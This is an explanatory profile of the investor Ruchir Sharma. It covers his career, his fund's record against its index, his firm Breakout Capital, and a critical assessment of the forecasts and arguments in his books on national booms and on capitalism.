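# Ruchir Sharma: career, books and views, from Morgan Stanley to Rockefeller International

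## Career: from newspaper columns in Delhi to Rockefeller International

Ruchir Sharma is an Indian-born investor and writer who has managed investments in the shares of developing countries for about three decades and written about markets in newspapers for slightly longer. He worked for Morgan Stanley's fund-management arm from 1996 to January 2022. Since February 2022 he has chaired Rockefeller International, the global arm of the American wealth manager Rockefeller Capital Management. He also runs his own investment firm, Breakout Capital, and writes a column for the Financial Times. His five books are *Breakout Nations* (2012), *The Rise and Fall of Nations* (2016), *Democracy on the Road* (2019), *The 10 Rules of Successful Nations* (2020) and *What Went Wrong with Capitalism* (2024). He is best known for arguing that national booms rarely last, that government support has distorted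 capitalism, and that investment in artificial intelligence has become a bubble. These views attract attention partly because he formed them while managing billions of dollars, so his record as an investor bears on how much weight they deserve.

Emerging markets are middle- and low-income economies whose shares and bonds are open to foreign investors, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. The label is loose, since companies that compile stock indexes also apply it to South Korea and Taiwan, which are rich. A few Asian countries dominate the usual benchmark, the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, which weights shares by market value. At the end of 2021, China made up 32% of the index, Taiwan 16%, and India and South Korea 12% each, according to *Decades of Data* (2022) by the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates. Ten years earlier, China's share was 18%.

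From 2016, Sharma was both an emerging-markets fund manager and a chief strategist. The manager of such a fund takes money from pension funds, insurers and private savers, decides which countries to favour, and buys shares there. Clients compare the fund's returns with the index because they could have bought the index itself at low cost. A chief strategist forms a view of economies, interest rates and markets across the world and explains it to colleagues and clients. Unlike a fund's quarterly returns, most of a strategist's opinions aren't measured numerically.

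### Education and first columns

Sharma's father was a naval officer whose posting changed every two years, so Sharma went to school in Mumbai, Delhi and Singapore. He has called his years in Singapore, in the mid to late 1980s, very important to him. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he contrasted Singapore, which gave its people economic freedom, with India, which was still largely socialist. He also remembered older pupils discussing the stock-market crash of 1987, when he was 13.

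He then took an undergraduate degree at Shri Ram College of Commerce in Delhi, which is his only formal training. He planned to take a doctorate in economics abroad but never did, though the press often calls him an economist. In 2012 he told Kanika Datta of the Indian daily Business Standard that he had joined a securities firm and begun writing for newspapers while waiting to leave for the doctorate. The firm was Prime Securities in Delhi, where he helped run the foreign-exchange business, according to his biography in a 2017 client presentation by Morgan Stanley Investment Management. He stayed only a couple of years, according to *Lunch with BS*, a 2016 Business Standard interview by A. K. Bhattacharya.

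Accounts of Sharma's first column differ. He told Datta that it was called "Forex Watch" and ran first in The Observer, an Indian newspaper, and later in The Economic Times, India's largest financial daily. According to his website and the press release on his appointment (Rockefeller Capital Management, 2022), he was writing for The Economic Times at 17; neither mentions The Observer. Other accounts call the column "For Ex" and date its start to 1991, when he would have been about 17 and had either not started his degree or only just begun it. The order of events in the 2012 interview, however, places the column after college. He told Bhattacharya that he wrote occasional articles as a student, which may explain both versions.

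Sharma's column led to his job at Morgan Stanley, which was then entering a newly liberalised India. Someone at the bank liked what he wrote, and the bank asked him, as he told Datta, "whether I want to study or make money". He took the job when he was about 22.

### Morgan Stanley, 1996 to 2022

Sharma started in Mumbai and was handling Asian markets when the 1997–98 financial crisis began. He travelled to countries where big brokerages were closing their offices, and he told Datta that this affected him more than the 2008 global crisis. He moved to New York in 2002, became co-head of the emerging-markets team in 2003 and its head in 2006, and added the title of chief global strategist in 2016. In November 2021 Morgan Stanley gave leadership of the team to Amy Oldenburg, its chief operating officer, with immediate effect, according to an internal memo seen by Reuters (*Morgan Stanley appoints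 new emerging markets equity head*, 2021). Sharma left on January 31, 2022.

By the end he had a team of 40 people in New York, Singapore, Hong Kong and Mumbai. The team chose countries first, reasoning that in emerging markets a company's country explains more of the difference in share returns than its industry does. It scored each country on ten rules, which covered subjects such as debt, inflation and the political cycle, and Sharma later turned these rules into books. In the December 2016 ranking that Morgan Stanley Investment Management showed clients, the Czech Republic came first of 20 countries with 63 points, China second from last with 43, and Russia last with 38. After the team had chosen countries, analysts picked 100 to 125 companies.

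Morgan Stanley Investment Management added new strategies as his profile grew. *Emerging Markets Portfolio* (2019), another client presentation, dates the frontier-markets strategy (for countries too small or undeveloped for the main index) to 2007, the Emerging Markets Leaders strategy to 2011 and the Special Situations strategy to 2018. The Breakout Nations strategy, named after his first book, began in 2014.

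Sources differ on how much money he managed. Outlook India's *Ruchir Sharma*, a profile from 2013, put it at over $25 billion, while Rockefeller Capital Management wrote of nearly $20 billion. Both may be right for their dates, because the total moved a great deal:

| Date | Team's assets |
| --- | --- |
| March 2016 | $20.6 billion |
| March 2017 | $23.2 billion |
| Early 2018 | $26.4 billion |
| September 2018 | $18.8 billion |
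| March 2019 | $16.6 billion |

The team's assets fell by 29% between the first and third quarters of 2018, according to the presentations for those quarters by Morgan Stanley Investment Management (2018). The index lost about 15% over the whole year, so falling prices alone can't explain the drop, and clients must have withdrawn money. The Breakout Nations strategy fell from $697 million to $92 million.

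### How the fund did against its index

Sharma's returns are on public record because of a small pension fund. The retirement system of Fort Pierce, Florida, put $1.9 million into Morgan Stanley's main emerging-markets fund in 1997, and the city has posted the managers' later presentations to the system's board. The Morgan Stanley fund was a modest part of what Sharma ran. Morgan Stanley Investment Management (2016) reported that it held $0.9 billion in March 2016. It belonged to the team's global strategy, which had $11.6 billion in all, and Sharma was the lead manager.

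From 2006, the year he became head, to 2016, the fund beat the index in six years, once by a hundredth of a percentage point, and trailed it in five. The widest gap came in 2009, when the index rose 78.5% and the fund 69.5% as markets rebounded from the financial crisis. Over the eleven years, the fund gained about 52% and the index 59%, based on compounding the yearly returns that Morgan Stanley Investment Management published.

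The date of measurement changes the picture a good deal, as the annual averages in the presentations show:

| Period | Fund, after fees | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years to March 2016 | −2.5% | −4.1% |
| Ten years to March 2016 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Ten years to March 2017 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Three years to March 2019 | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| Five years to March 2019 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Ten years to March 2019 | 8.3% | 8.9% |

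By the spring of 2016, Sharma had beaten the index by a clear margin over the previous five years. That summer Barron's, the American investment weekly, put him on its cover as "Wall Street's New Global Thinker". His investment performance was poor over the next three years.

China looks like a large part of the reason. In March 2017 the fund had 18.2% of its money there, against 26.7% in the index. By the team's analysis, more than half of the index's return from 2016 to 2018 came from China, and half came from technology shares. In 2019 Morgan Stanley Investment Management gave the Fort Pierce board the team's second explanation, that fast-growing economies normally give the best share returns but slow-growing ones did better in those years. That would hurt anyone who picks countries by their growth prospects. Some of the shortfall came from uninvested cash. In the first quarter of 2019,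 when the fund trailed by 2.4 percentage points before fees, cash accounted for 1.4 points and the fund's Chinese position for 0.9, with smaller gains and losses elsewhere.

In his favour, the fund's returns are after expenses of about 1.05% a year, which an index doesn't have. Before expenses, the fund roughly matched the index over both of the later ten-year periods, and may have slightly beaten it. Its value also fluctuated less than the index's, at least in the three years to March 2017.

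His last years were uneven. The fund fell 17.3% in 2018, when the index fell 14.6%, then gained 19.4% in 2019 against the index's 18.4%, according to Morgan Stanley's *Emerging Markets Portfolio*, the fund's web page. It lagged again in 2020, gaining 14.6% against 18.3%. In 2021 it gained 3.6% while the index lost 2.5%, which brought both four-year totals to about 17%. Over his whole time in charge, the team's choices earned roughly enough to cover its fees. That is respectable for a fund manager, but it is not strong evidence that he judged countries better than investors as a whole did.

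### Rockefeller and Breakout Capital

As chairman of Rockefeller International, Sharma advises Rockefeller Capital Management, serves as a resource for its financial advisers and their clients, and acts as "a global brand ambassador", according to the firm's press release. He also got a seat on its management committee, but his duties do not include choosing shares. The firm grew out of the family office that John D. Rockefeller founded in 1882, and took its current form in 2018. At the end of 2021 it looked after about $95 billion for wealthy families and institutions. Its chief executive, Gregory Fleming, had been a senior executive at Morgan Stanley, where he worked with Sharma.

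He does that at Breakout Capital, which he founded in 2022 and where he is chief investment officer. Rockefeller announced that it would be a partner in the firm, and Bloomberg reported in *India's Wealth Manager 360 One Plans New Fund Amid Growth Drive* (2024) that the firm started with Rockefeller's backing. Rockefeller probably holds a minority stake, since Breakout Capital lists only Sharma as a partner with 25% or more in the brochure that American rules require of investment advisers.

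Breakout is small compared with his old team. It managed $616 million at the end of 2023 and $611 million in March 2025, when it had 15 employees, according to the regulatory data in AUM13F's *Breakout Capital Partners LP*. About three-quarters of the 2025 figure was in its own private funds, and the rest belonged to insurance companies. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, have since become clients, and FINTRX's *Breakout Capital Partners*, a more recent database entry, lists them as 42% of the client base. If that share refers to assets and the older clients' holdings are about the same size as before, the firm would now manage around $1 billion, but this is an inference that no filed figure confirms. In 2024, the Indian wealth manager 360 One also planned to raise $200 million from its clients for Sharma's main fund.

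Breakout invests by the method Sharma used at Morgan Stanley. It mostly buys shares it expects to rise, and it chooses countries using his ten rules. Part of its portfolio is public because the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires larger managers to report their US-listed holdings every quarter. Arkolith's *Breakout Capital Partners, LP* lists eight such holdings at the end of June 2026, worth $164 million. The largest was MakeMyTrip, an Indian travel company, followed by the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco and a fund that tracks Malaysian shares. The reports cover only a fraction of the firm's investments, because they exclude shares it holds directly on exchanges in Mumbai or São Paulo. There is also no public record of Breakout's returns to compare with the Morgan Stanley record, because private funds don't have to publish their returns.

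### The columns and the conflict of interest

Sharma kept writing throughout his investing career. After The Economic Times, he was a contributing editor at Newsweek and wrote often for The Wall Street Journal. He was a contributing opinion writer at The New York Times from 2016 to early 2021. Then, while still at Morgan Stanley, he became a contributing editor at the Financial Times with a column every other Monday, having written for the paper occasionally since 2012, according to InPublishing's *FT appoints Ruchir Sharma*.

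Sharma has summed up his two careers in one line: "I invest for the dough. I write for the show." He told Bhattacharya that everything he earns from articles and books goes to charity, but his published views could still benefit his investment business. Breakout charges its clients a percentage of their assets and a performance fee, so Sharma earns more when money flows into emerging markets and prices there rise. In print he argues that American assets are overpriced, and he has warned about AI shares in particular. On joining Rockefeller he told InvestmentNews, in *Morgan Stanley veteran Sharma joins Rockefeller* (2022), that the United States had 25% of the world economy and 60% of its stock-market value, which he called "a huge disconnect". Readers whom he persuades to sell American shares could reinvest the money through his firm.

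Bhattacharya put the question to him directly in 2016. Sharma replied that there had been no conflict so far and that his employers had no complaints. That is a weak answer, because an employer that sells emerging-markets funds has the same interest as he does. His record is a better defence. In 2012, while he ran Morgan Stanley's emerging-markets team, he told readers that the boom in those countries would not repeat itself and that the United States was due for a comeback, neither of which can have helped him sell his own funds. But he was an employee of a large bank then, and he has more to gain from being believed now that he owns a firm that invests in little besides emerging markets.

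## Why national booms rarely last: the books on rising and falling economies

In 2012, Sharma warned that the boom in Brazil, Russia, India and China had been a one-off and that most of the four would soon slow down. He made this argument in his first book, *Breakout Nations*, and later that year in an essay for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. Investors had called the four countries the BRICs since 2001, when Jim O'Neill of Goldman Sachs coined the name, and many expected them to overtake the rich countries within a few decades.

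### The case against straight-line forecasts

Sharma's evidence starts with the unusual growth of the 2000s. Developing economies grew by about 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 3.5% in the 1980s and 1990s, then by 7.5% from 2003 to 2008, according to the figures he gave in a New York talk, the Carnegie Council's *Breakout Nations* (2013). In a normal year 15 to 20% of these economies shrink, but in 2007 only three did. Because well-run and badly run countries boomed together, he concluded that the cause lay outside them, in easy money worldwide (low interest rates and plentiful credit) and, for exporters like Brazil and Russia, in high commodity prices. Anyone who extended Brazil's growth trend to 2040 was assuming that the easy money would last.

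In his Foreign Affairs essay *Broken BRICs*, Sharma examined the growth of emerging markets since 1950. In an average decade, only a third of them grew by 5% or more a year. Less than a quarter kept up that pace for two decades, and a tenth for three. Six economies, all in East and Southeast Asia, kept it up for four decades.

These odds are ambiguous. If nearly a quarter of *all* emerging markets had two good decades in a row, then as many as seven in ten of those with one good decade went on to a second, and booms last rather well. In his talk, however, Sharma said that only a quarter of the countries that grow fast in one decade do so in the next, which is no better than the odds for a country picked at random. Independent research tends to support him. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found a correlation of only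 0.1 to 0.3 between a country's growth in one decade and the next, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

Sharma explains the pattern as a cycle in which a crisis forces a government to reform, the reforms bring a boom, the boom makes leaders complacent, and complacency leads to the next crisis. Fast growth also gets harder as a country gets richer. He also points to failed predictions. In the 1960s the IMF and the World Bank expected Burma, the Philippines and Sri Lanka to be the next Asian success stories, and in the 1980s Japan was expected to overtake America. So he limits his own forecasts to three to five years, or ten at most, and mocks projections for 2050 on the grounds that nobody will be around to check them.

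### What counts as a breakout nation

Sharma defines a breakout nation as one that grows faster than other countries at its own income level and faster than people expect. In 2013, income per head was about $1,500 in India and $45,000 in the United States. He said India would need to grow by 6 to 7% a year to qualify, but the United States by only 3%, because a rich country with an ageing workforce can't grow as fast as a poor one. India was growing at 4.5 to 5%, so it fell short by this standard even though its growth was more than twice the US rate.

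People had told him that 5% growth was not bad in a slow world. He replied that at India's income level it "feels like a recession", because too many people stay poor and because Indians had come to expect 8 or 9%.

The definition depends partly on expectations, which are subjective. There is no agreed figure for what countries in an income class should achieve, so Sharma chooses his own, but he published it, so readers can check his predictions.

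### The ten rules

His second book on the subject moved from naming countries to listing signs of change. *The Rise and Fall of Nations* (2016) gives Sharma's rules a chapter each:

| Rule | What Sharma looks for |
| --- | --- |
| People Matter | Fast growth in the number of people of working age |
| The Circle of Life | A fresh leader with a mandate to reform, often after a crisis |
| Good Billionaires, Bad Billionaires | Fortunes from productive industries, not from connections or inheritance |
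| Perils of the State | A government that doesn't spend or meddle more than its peers |
| The Geographic Sweet Spot | A good position on trade routes and open trade with neighbours |
| Factories First | Rising investment, above all in manufacturing |
| The Price of Onions | Low inflation, especially in food |
| Cheap Is Good | A currency that makes the country feel cheap |
| The Kiss of Debt | Private debt that isn't racing ahead of the economy |
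| The Hype Watch | Little excitement in the world's media |

*The 10 Rules of Successful Nations* (2020) is a "slim primer" adapted from the 2016 book, according to Ruchir Sharma's website. Penguin's summary says the book claims that robots are a blessing, that currency crises begin when well-informed locals move their money out, and that debt crises start in private companies. In 2012 Sharma had counted 124 emerging countries that had grown by 5% a year for a decade since 1980, found that 52% were democratic and 48% authoritarian, and concluded that the political system didn't matter. By 2020 he had changed his mind, and held that successful nations prefer democrats to autocrats, according to his speakers' agency, Leigh Bureau.

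### Workers, billionaires and debt

Of Sharma's rules, the one on population has the strongest basis in arithmetic. An economy's potential growth is roughly the growth of its labour force plus the growth of output per worker, so a shortage of new workers slows it almost by definition. *The Demographics of Stagnation* (2016), another Foreign Affairs essay, examines 56 cases since 1960 in which a country's economy grew by 6% or more a year for at least a decade. The population aged 15 to 64 grew by an average of 2.7% a year during these booms. It grew by more than 2% in three-quarters of them, and Sharma made 2% his threshold. He also found 38 decades in which a country's working-age population shrank. Economic growth averaged 1.5% in those decades, and the only three booms were in small countries recovering from political turmoil.

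The 2% line is a weaker signal than "three-quarters" suggests, because more than 60% of the 698 decades in his data cleared it. By a rough estimate, a country above the line was at most about twice as likely to boom as one below it. Sharma warns that only a quarter of the decades with fast population growth brought 6% economic growth. The rule also predicts the size of an economy better than the prosperity of its people. The British economist Duncan Weldon made a related point in his review, *How poor nations become rich* (2016), that America's lead over Europe looks less impressive per head. Axios' *Where working-age populations are shrinking* (2024) reported work by Charles Kenny and George Yang showing that the economies of Japan, Germany, Spain and China all kept growing as their working-age populations fell.

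Sharma uses the Forbes list of billionaires to gauge inequality. The usual measure, the Gini coefficient, is published years late. In an extract from *The Rise and Fall of Nations*, he notes that in mid-2015 the World Bank's newest score for France dated from 2005. He calculates billionaires' total wealth as a share of GDP, then works out how much of it is inherited and how much comes from "bad" industries such as mining, oil and property, where success often depends on access to politicians. Billionaires' wealth averaged about 10% of GDP, and he treats anything more than five points above that as a threat, according to *Bad Billionaires, Crony Capitalism During UPA Now Declines* (2016), his adaptation of the chapter for Indian readers. India stood at 14%, but the share of its billionaire wealth in "good" industries had risen by 22 points in five years, to 53%.

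He argues that this should affect growth because businesses that depend on connections add little to productivity, and because public anger at them pushes governments to redistribute wealth instead of helping to create it. The economist Caroline Freund, whose research the World Bank described on its blog, agrees that crony capitalism lowers productivity. The rule has been fairly good at warning of political upheaval. In 2016, the four countries over the line were Russia, Taiwan, Malaysia and Chile. In 2018, after a corruption scandal, Malaysian voters threw out the coalition that had governed since independence, and Chile had mass protests over inequality in 2019. But Taiwan prospered without any revolt. In a column on the newest list, Sharma (2025) described Sweden as the country in most danger, with billionaire wealth at 31% of GDP.

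Sharma watches how fast debt rises more than how high it is. His warning sign in the book is an increase in private debt of 40 percentage points of GDP within five years. After such increases, growth has fallen by more than half on average. Lenders who expand that fast run out of sound borrowers and start funding weak ones. Later the borrowers have to repay instead of spending, and banks with bad loans lend less. *The Coming China Crisis*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, uses a similar rule but sets the threshold at a rise of only about 17% in five years, which would give warnings earlier and presumably more often.

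### The objections

Many economists who study long-run growth emphasize different factors from Sharma's. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), trace prosperity to institutions that take generations to form, such as secure property rights and open politics. Others stress education. The Japan Times' *Can the BRICS fulfill their former promise* (2015) begins its account of growth with poor countries' lack of machinery and trained workers. If these explanations are right, a new leader or a cheap currency affects growth for only a few years.

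Sharma's answer is that people need to know about the next few years. Academic books on the world economy "have zero practical value", he said in China Daily's *Proceed with caution, guru warns* (2016), because they ignore the next five or ten years. That is rude, but he has a point. Institutions and schooling change slowly while growth varies widely from decade to decade, so they can't explain most of the variation. But Easterly and his colleagues, who showed how much growth varies, attributed a good deal of the variation to luck, such as swings in export prices, and no list of rules can forecast that.

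Sharma may also have fitted the rules to the past. He drew them from booms and busts since 1960 and illustrates them with the same cases. With ten rules and no fixed weights, a reader can explain almost any outcome afterwards. He concedes that judging inequality takes "political art" more than economic science. The Economist's review, carried in the Star Tribune, called the book "disarmingly honest" but "sometimes rambling", with "an unashamedly business-class view of the world". Weldon was more impressed, mainly because a five-year horizon makes the forecasts testable.

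When Bhattacharya raised two failed forecasts from the first book, for Turkey and Nigeria, Sharma replied that this is the risk of predicting, that nobody knew what would happen to oil prices, and that Turkey was not so badly off. He said the ten rules should stand the test of time. But a forecast for Nigeria depends largely on oil prices, which none of the rules predicts.

People in India complained that Sharma was too gloomy. He had given the country even odds of breaking out, and he repeated "about a 50/50 chance" to Fortune in early 2013, when growth had slipped and corruption scandals had stalled the government. He added that individual Indian states might break out even if the country didn't. This is the least informative of his calls because even odds are hard to prove wrong.

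### How the forecasts of 2012 and 2013 turned out

The World Bank's growth figures allow a rough check. The averages below are rounded to about half a percentage point and cover 2013 to 2019, a period that suits Sharma's horizon and leaves out the pandemic.

| Country | Sharma's call | Average yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philippines | Likely star of the poorest group | 6.5% |
| Indonesia | Likely star of the poorest group | 5% |
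| Sri Lanka | Likely star of the poorest group | 4% |
| Nigeria | Likely star of the poorest group | 2.5% |
| Thailand | Best hope in its income class | 3% |
| Turkey | Good chance of 4–5% | 5% |
| Poland | Some chance of 4–5% | 4% |
| South Korea | Good chance of 3% | 3% |
| Czech Republic | Good chance of 3% | 3% |
| India | Even odds; needs 6–7% | 6.5–7% |
| Brazil | Disappointment; needs 4–5% | 0% |
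| Russia | Disappointment; needs 4–5% | 1% |
| United States | Breakout nation of the rich world; needs 3% | 2.5% |
| China | Slowdown to 5–6% | 7% |

He was right on the main claim. Emerging economies as a group grew by about 4.5% a year over this period, according to the IMF, close to the 5% he had called the new normal, and Brazil and Russia did worse than he feared. Their stock markets had their worst decade since the 1930s, as he later wrote in a column collected in *Bylined Articles* on his website.

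Sharma's record at picking winners is mixed. He was right about the Philippines, but he also picked Nigeria, which went into recession in 2016, and Sri Lanka, which defaulted on its debts in 2022. Thailand was his worst pick, because he expected it to lead an income class ($5,000 to $10,000 a head) that included China, which grew more than twice as fast. Turkey hit its growth target, but its currency fell so far that income per head dropped from about $12,500 to $9,000, and foreign investors are paid in dollars. He also underestimated Vietnam. *Breakout Nations* rated it poorly because of its roads and infrastructure, according to a review by Levin for the London School of Economics, and it went on to grow by 6.5 to 7% a year. In 2020 Sharma asked in The New York Times whether Vietnam was the next "Asian miracle".

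India narrowly met his standard, growing over 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 before slumping to under 4% in 2019. It has grown quickly again since the pandemic, so the critics who wanted better odds were closer to the truth. But Sharma points out that India's average income in 2022 was about 18% of the world average, the same as just after independence.

Sharma's best forecast was the American comeback, an unfashionable view so soon after the 2008 crisis. He pointed to a cheap dollar, flat wages, falling private debt, cheap energy and a lead in technology. US growth fell short of 3%, but it was about one percentage point a year higher than the euro area's and 1.5 points higher than Japan's.

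### China's slowdown and the missing crisis

Sharma predicted both a slowdown and a debt crisis in China, and only the slowdown has happened. He expected growth to slow because the country was getting richer, its workforce was about to shrink, and it needed over three dollars of new debt for each dollar of growth, up from one dollar before 2007. By official figures, the slowdown came later than he predicted. In 2016 he wrote that China would "almost certainly not grow at six percent in the coming years", but it reported growth of 6% or more every year until the pandemic. He thinks the official figures are too high, but economists who have rechecked them have reached different conclusions. One estimate lowers annual growth from 2010 to 2016 by 1.8 percentage points, which would make his forecasts about right, while another finds that growth was higher than reported.

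Sharma's claim about a crisis in China was bolder. By the time of the Carnegie Endowment's Washington event *China Faces the Kiss of Debt* (2015), no other developing country had run up so much debt so fast. Sharma wrote in The New York Times in June 2016 that binges on this scale had always ended in a severe recession, a financial crisis or both. The Economist had just reached a similar conclusion, that real trouble was a matter of "when, not if", as the Carnegie Endowment (2016) noted.

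By January 2020 neither had come, and in a column titled "How Technology Saved China's Economy" Sharma credited the country's internet companies with providing a new source of growth. That is probably only part of the explanation. The Chinese state owns the big banks and many of their largest borrowers, and it restricts the movement of money abroad, so it can keep bad loans going for a long time. Property developers started to collapse in 2021, but a banking crisis hasn't followed. The debt rule was right that growth would slow, but its "always" did not hold in China, its biggest case so far.

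Sharma has since become gloomier about China. In *China: Forever No* (2022), he put the country's potential growth at 2.5% a year and said it would not overtake America until 2060, if ever. China has since reported growth of about 5% a year. In 2023 he said China's rise was reversing, because its share of the world economy had peaked at 18.4% in 2021 and was falling. Much of that fall comes from measuring the share in dollars while the Chinese currency weakened and Chinese prices barely rose. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, the share has kept growing.

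In a July 2026 Financial Times column, "AI Is Not Enough to Arrest China's Decline", he addressed the strongest counter-argument, China's skill in AI. He argued that this skill hides "deep rot elsewhere in its economy". According to the summary in Acento's *Inteligencia artificial no puede frenar declive de China* (2026), even official figures show that the boost from AI is too small to offset a shrinking workforce, rising debt and a collapsed property market. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had described the same mixture of remarkable technology and worrying fundamentals in *The China Economic Challenge* (2025).

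A blogger called dangay replied in *Another mainstream economist misrepresents China* that 2021 is a misleading starting year, and that Sharma assumes a country must fail without a fixed list of ingredients for growth. Both criticisms have some force. The column also fits poorly with Sharma's earlier writing. In 2016 he suggested that robots might arrive just in time to replace missing workers, and in 2020 he thought that technology had already rescued China once. He may still be right that AI is too small a part of the economy to rescue China again, but the column is too recent to test.

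### On the road in India

Sharma gets many of his ideas from travel. For years he spent about a week each month in a different developing country, studying the figures first and then talking to everyone from ministers to taxi drivers. *Breakout Nations* grew out of such trips in late 2010. At a lavish party outside Delhi, a 25-year-old who took him for a rich foreign investor asked, "Where else will the money go?" Sharma took the question as a sign of overconfidence. In Rio he paid $25 for a cocktail, which suggested to him that the currency was overpriced. He checked this against Brazil's trade figures, which showed exports other than commodities falling. Such stories prove nothing on their own, since he could have met an overconfident young man in any country, but he uses them to decide which numbers to look up.

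*Democracy on the Road* (2019) applies the method to Indian politics. Since 1998 Sharma has followed elections with a group of about 20 journalists, driving between rallies and interviewing politicians in private. By 2023 he had made 30 such trips. They made him doubt generalizations about India as a whole, which he compares to a continent of separate states, each with its own communities and languages. He thinks the central government should give the states more freedom to run themselves.

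The trips also led him to give up a hope he had grown up with, that an Indian Ronald Reagan would cut back the government. He concluded that every major party, including the Bharatiya Janata Party of Narendra Modi, whom many investors had taken for a free-marketeer, believes in a large state that directs the economy and hands out benefits. Sharma's own distrust of the state goes back to his grandfather, who died in a public hospital after it left an untrained night aide to attempt emergency heart surgery. Yet under these same parties India grew as fast as he had said a breakout nation should, and his rule on the perils of the state doesn't easily explain that.

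## Capitalism and the growing state: the argument of What Went Wrong with Capitalism

In *What Went Wrong with Capitalism*, Sharma (2024) extends his distrust of the Indian state to rich countries. He argues that government there has grown for a century, and that the effects on markets explain why many young Americans have lost faith in capitalism. He rejects the common explanation that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut government back in the 1980s and left markets with too little restraint, because in his view government never shrank. He agrees with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders that America has "socialism for the very rich", but he blames too much government, while Sanders blames too little.

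### What grew, and when

Most of Sharma's figures are averages across the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Stimulus here means government support plus central-bank money.

| Share of GDP | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government spending | About 12% (1930) | 48% (recent) |
| Central government debt | 30% (1980) | Almost 120% (before the pandemic) |
| Stimulus in a recession | About 1% (early 1980s and 1990) | Over 12% (2008), 35% (2020) |
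| Financial markets | Slightly over 100% (1970s) | Nearly 400% (before the pandemic) |

Tax revenue hardly changed as a share of GDP, so governments borrowed to cover the difference. Regulation grew too. Sharma said in *America's Addiction to Easy Money* (2024), a Chicago Booth Review podcast, that the United States had added 3,000 rules a year for 20 years and withdrawn only 20 in total.

The figures on debt and rescues support Sharma's argument better than those on spending. US federal spending was about 21% of GDP in both 1980 and 2019, so most of its growth as a share of the economy came before Reagan. Sharma also says American government spending rose from 4% of GDP in 1930 to 36%, but the 4% appears to cover only federal spending, while the 36% includes state and local spending. He is right that government didn't retreat, which the economist Michael Munger called "obviously correct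 on reflection" in his Econlib review of the book. But people who blame the 1980s often mean lower top tax rates, weaker unions and looser financial regulation, and steady total spending doesn't disprove their argument.

### From a softened recession to a zombie company

Sharma argues that when a central bank and a treasury soften a downturn, they also raise asset prices. The central bank cuts interest rates and buys bonds with newly created money (quantitative easing), and the treasury lends to troubled companies or guarantees their debts. Cheap credit leads buyers to accept lower returns, so they pay more for the same asset. A building that earns $6 million a year in rent is worth $100 million to a buyer who wants a 6% return, but $300 million to one who will accept 2%. The owner becomes $200 million richer without building anything, while people who own no property or shares gain nothing.

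Cheap credit also keeps weak firms alive. For example, a company that owes $100 million and earns $4 million a year before interest can pay the $2 million in annual interest due at a 2% rate. At 6%, it owes $6 million in interest, falls $2 million short every year, and must borrow more or close. If lenders keep it going because they expect a rescue or lower rates, it becomes a zombie company. If a newcomer could earn $8 million a year with the same buildings and staff, the economy forgoes $4 million each year the old firm stays open.

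Meanwhile, large firms borrow on the best terms, buy up rivals and can afford the lawyers that regulation requires. With fewer start-ups and fewer failures, the economy loses what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction", and productivity, or output per worker, grows more slowly. US productivity growth has more than halved since 1980, to barely over 1% a year since 2010. Pay stagnates while the rich get richer, and voters turn against capitalism.

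### How the argument developed

Sharma told McKinsey in *Ruchir Sharma on the pitfalls and promise of the capitalist system* that the book came from his outrage at who had benefited from pandemic spending. He had already set out most of the mechanism in "The Rescues Ruining Capitalism", a Wall Street Journal essay of July 2020. In that essay, he wrote that zombie companies had risen from 2% of listed US firms in the 1980s to 19% just before the pandemic, according to Bacon's condensation, *How Fed Policy Is Wrecking the Economy*. He also noted that the number of listed companies had nearly halved since 1996 and that the default rate had fallen in step with productivity growth.

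Sharma found a new example in the bank failures of March 2023. When depositors fled Silicon Valley Bank, the US government protected all of them, including those with far more than the insured $250,000. In a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald carried, he traced such rescues to 1984, when regulators gave unlimited protection to depositors at Continental Illinois, the first US bank they considered too big to fail. In the column's opening, which appears in Today in the Markets' *The unstoppable rise of government rescues*, he conceded that governments can no longer refuse to step in, because easy money has made markets so large and interconnected that even a midsize bank's failure could bring down others.

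A month later he used the same rescue to support another claim from the 2020 essay, that easy money helps giant companies grow. He wrote in a column reposted by Today in the Markets that shares in the largest technology firms had soared after the rescue. The number of companies that had stayed among the ten biggest in the US for a decade rose from three in 1990 to six by the end of the 2010s.

### Remedies and model countries

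The book offers few remedies, partly by design. Sharma told McKinsey that offering fixes is pointless because governments cut spending only in a crisis. He expects one when investors stop funding American deficits of 6% of GDP. He does favour letting more companies fail, ending emergency policies when the emergency ends, simplifying regulation, and making it easier to build homes. He also wants tougher action against monopolies, which many free-market writers oppose.

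Sharma's models are three countries at different income levels. In *Where Capitalism Is Working*, an essay adapted from the book, Sharma (2024) praises Switzerland for matching Scandinavian welfare with public spending of 35% of GDP, compared with 55% in Sweden. Taiwan's government spends about 20% of GDP, employs one worker in 30, and kept its 2020 stimulus below 7% of GDP. Vietnam sold more than 11,000 state companies and tripled its average income in three decades.

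Switzerland, Taiwan and Vietnam show that a country can prosper with modest government spending, but they are weaker evidence that it must avoid easy money or an active state. Switzerland's central bank was a pioneer of very low interest rates, and in 2023 the state had to organize a rescue of the bank Credit Suisse, as the Finnish economist Tarkka (2024) points out in *Onko kapitalismia edes kokeiltu?*. Sharma admits that the low rates drove Swiss private debt to 280% of GDP. Taiwan's government set up the science parks and recruited the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, and Vietnam's remaining state firms still produce a third of its GDP.

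### How much damage zombies do

The damage zombie firms do depends first on how many there are. The Japan Times (2020) cited an analysis that put them at about 10% of firms across 79 countries, and a Deutsche Bank estimate of about 20% for listed US companies. In *U.S. Zombie Firms* (2021), Giovanni Favara, Camelia Minoiu and Ander Perez-Orive of the Federal Reserve used a stricter definition and found that about 10% of listed companies and 5% of private ones were zombies. Listed companies also include young biotechnology and software firms that expect to lose money for years but aren't failing.

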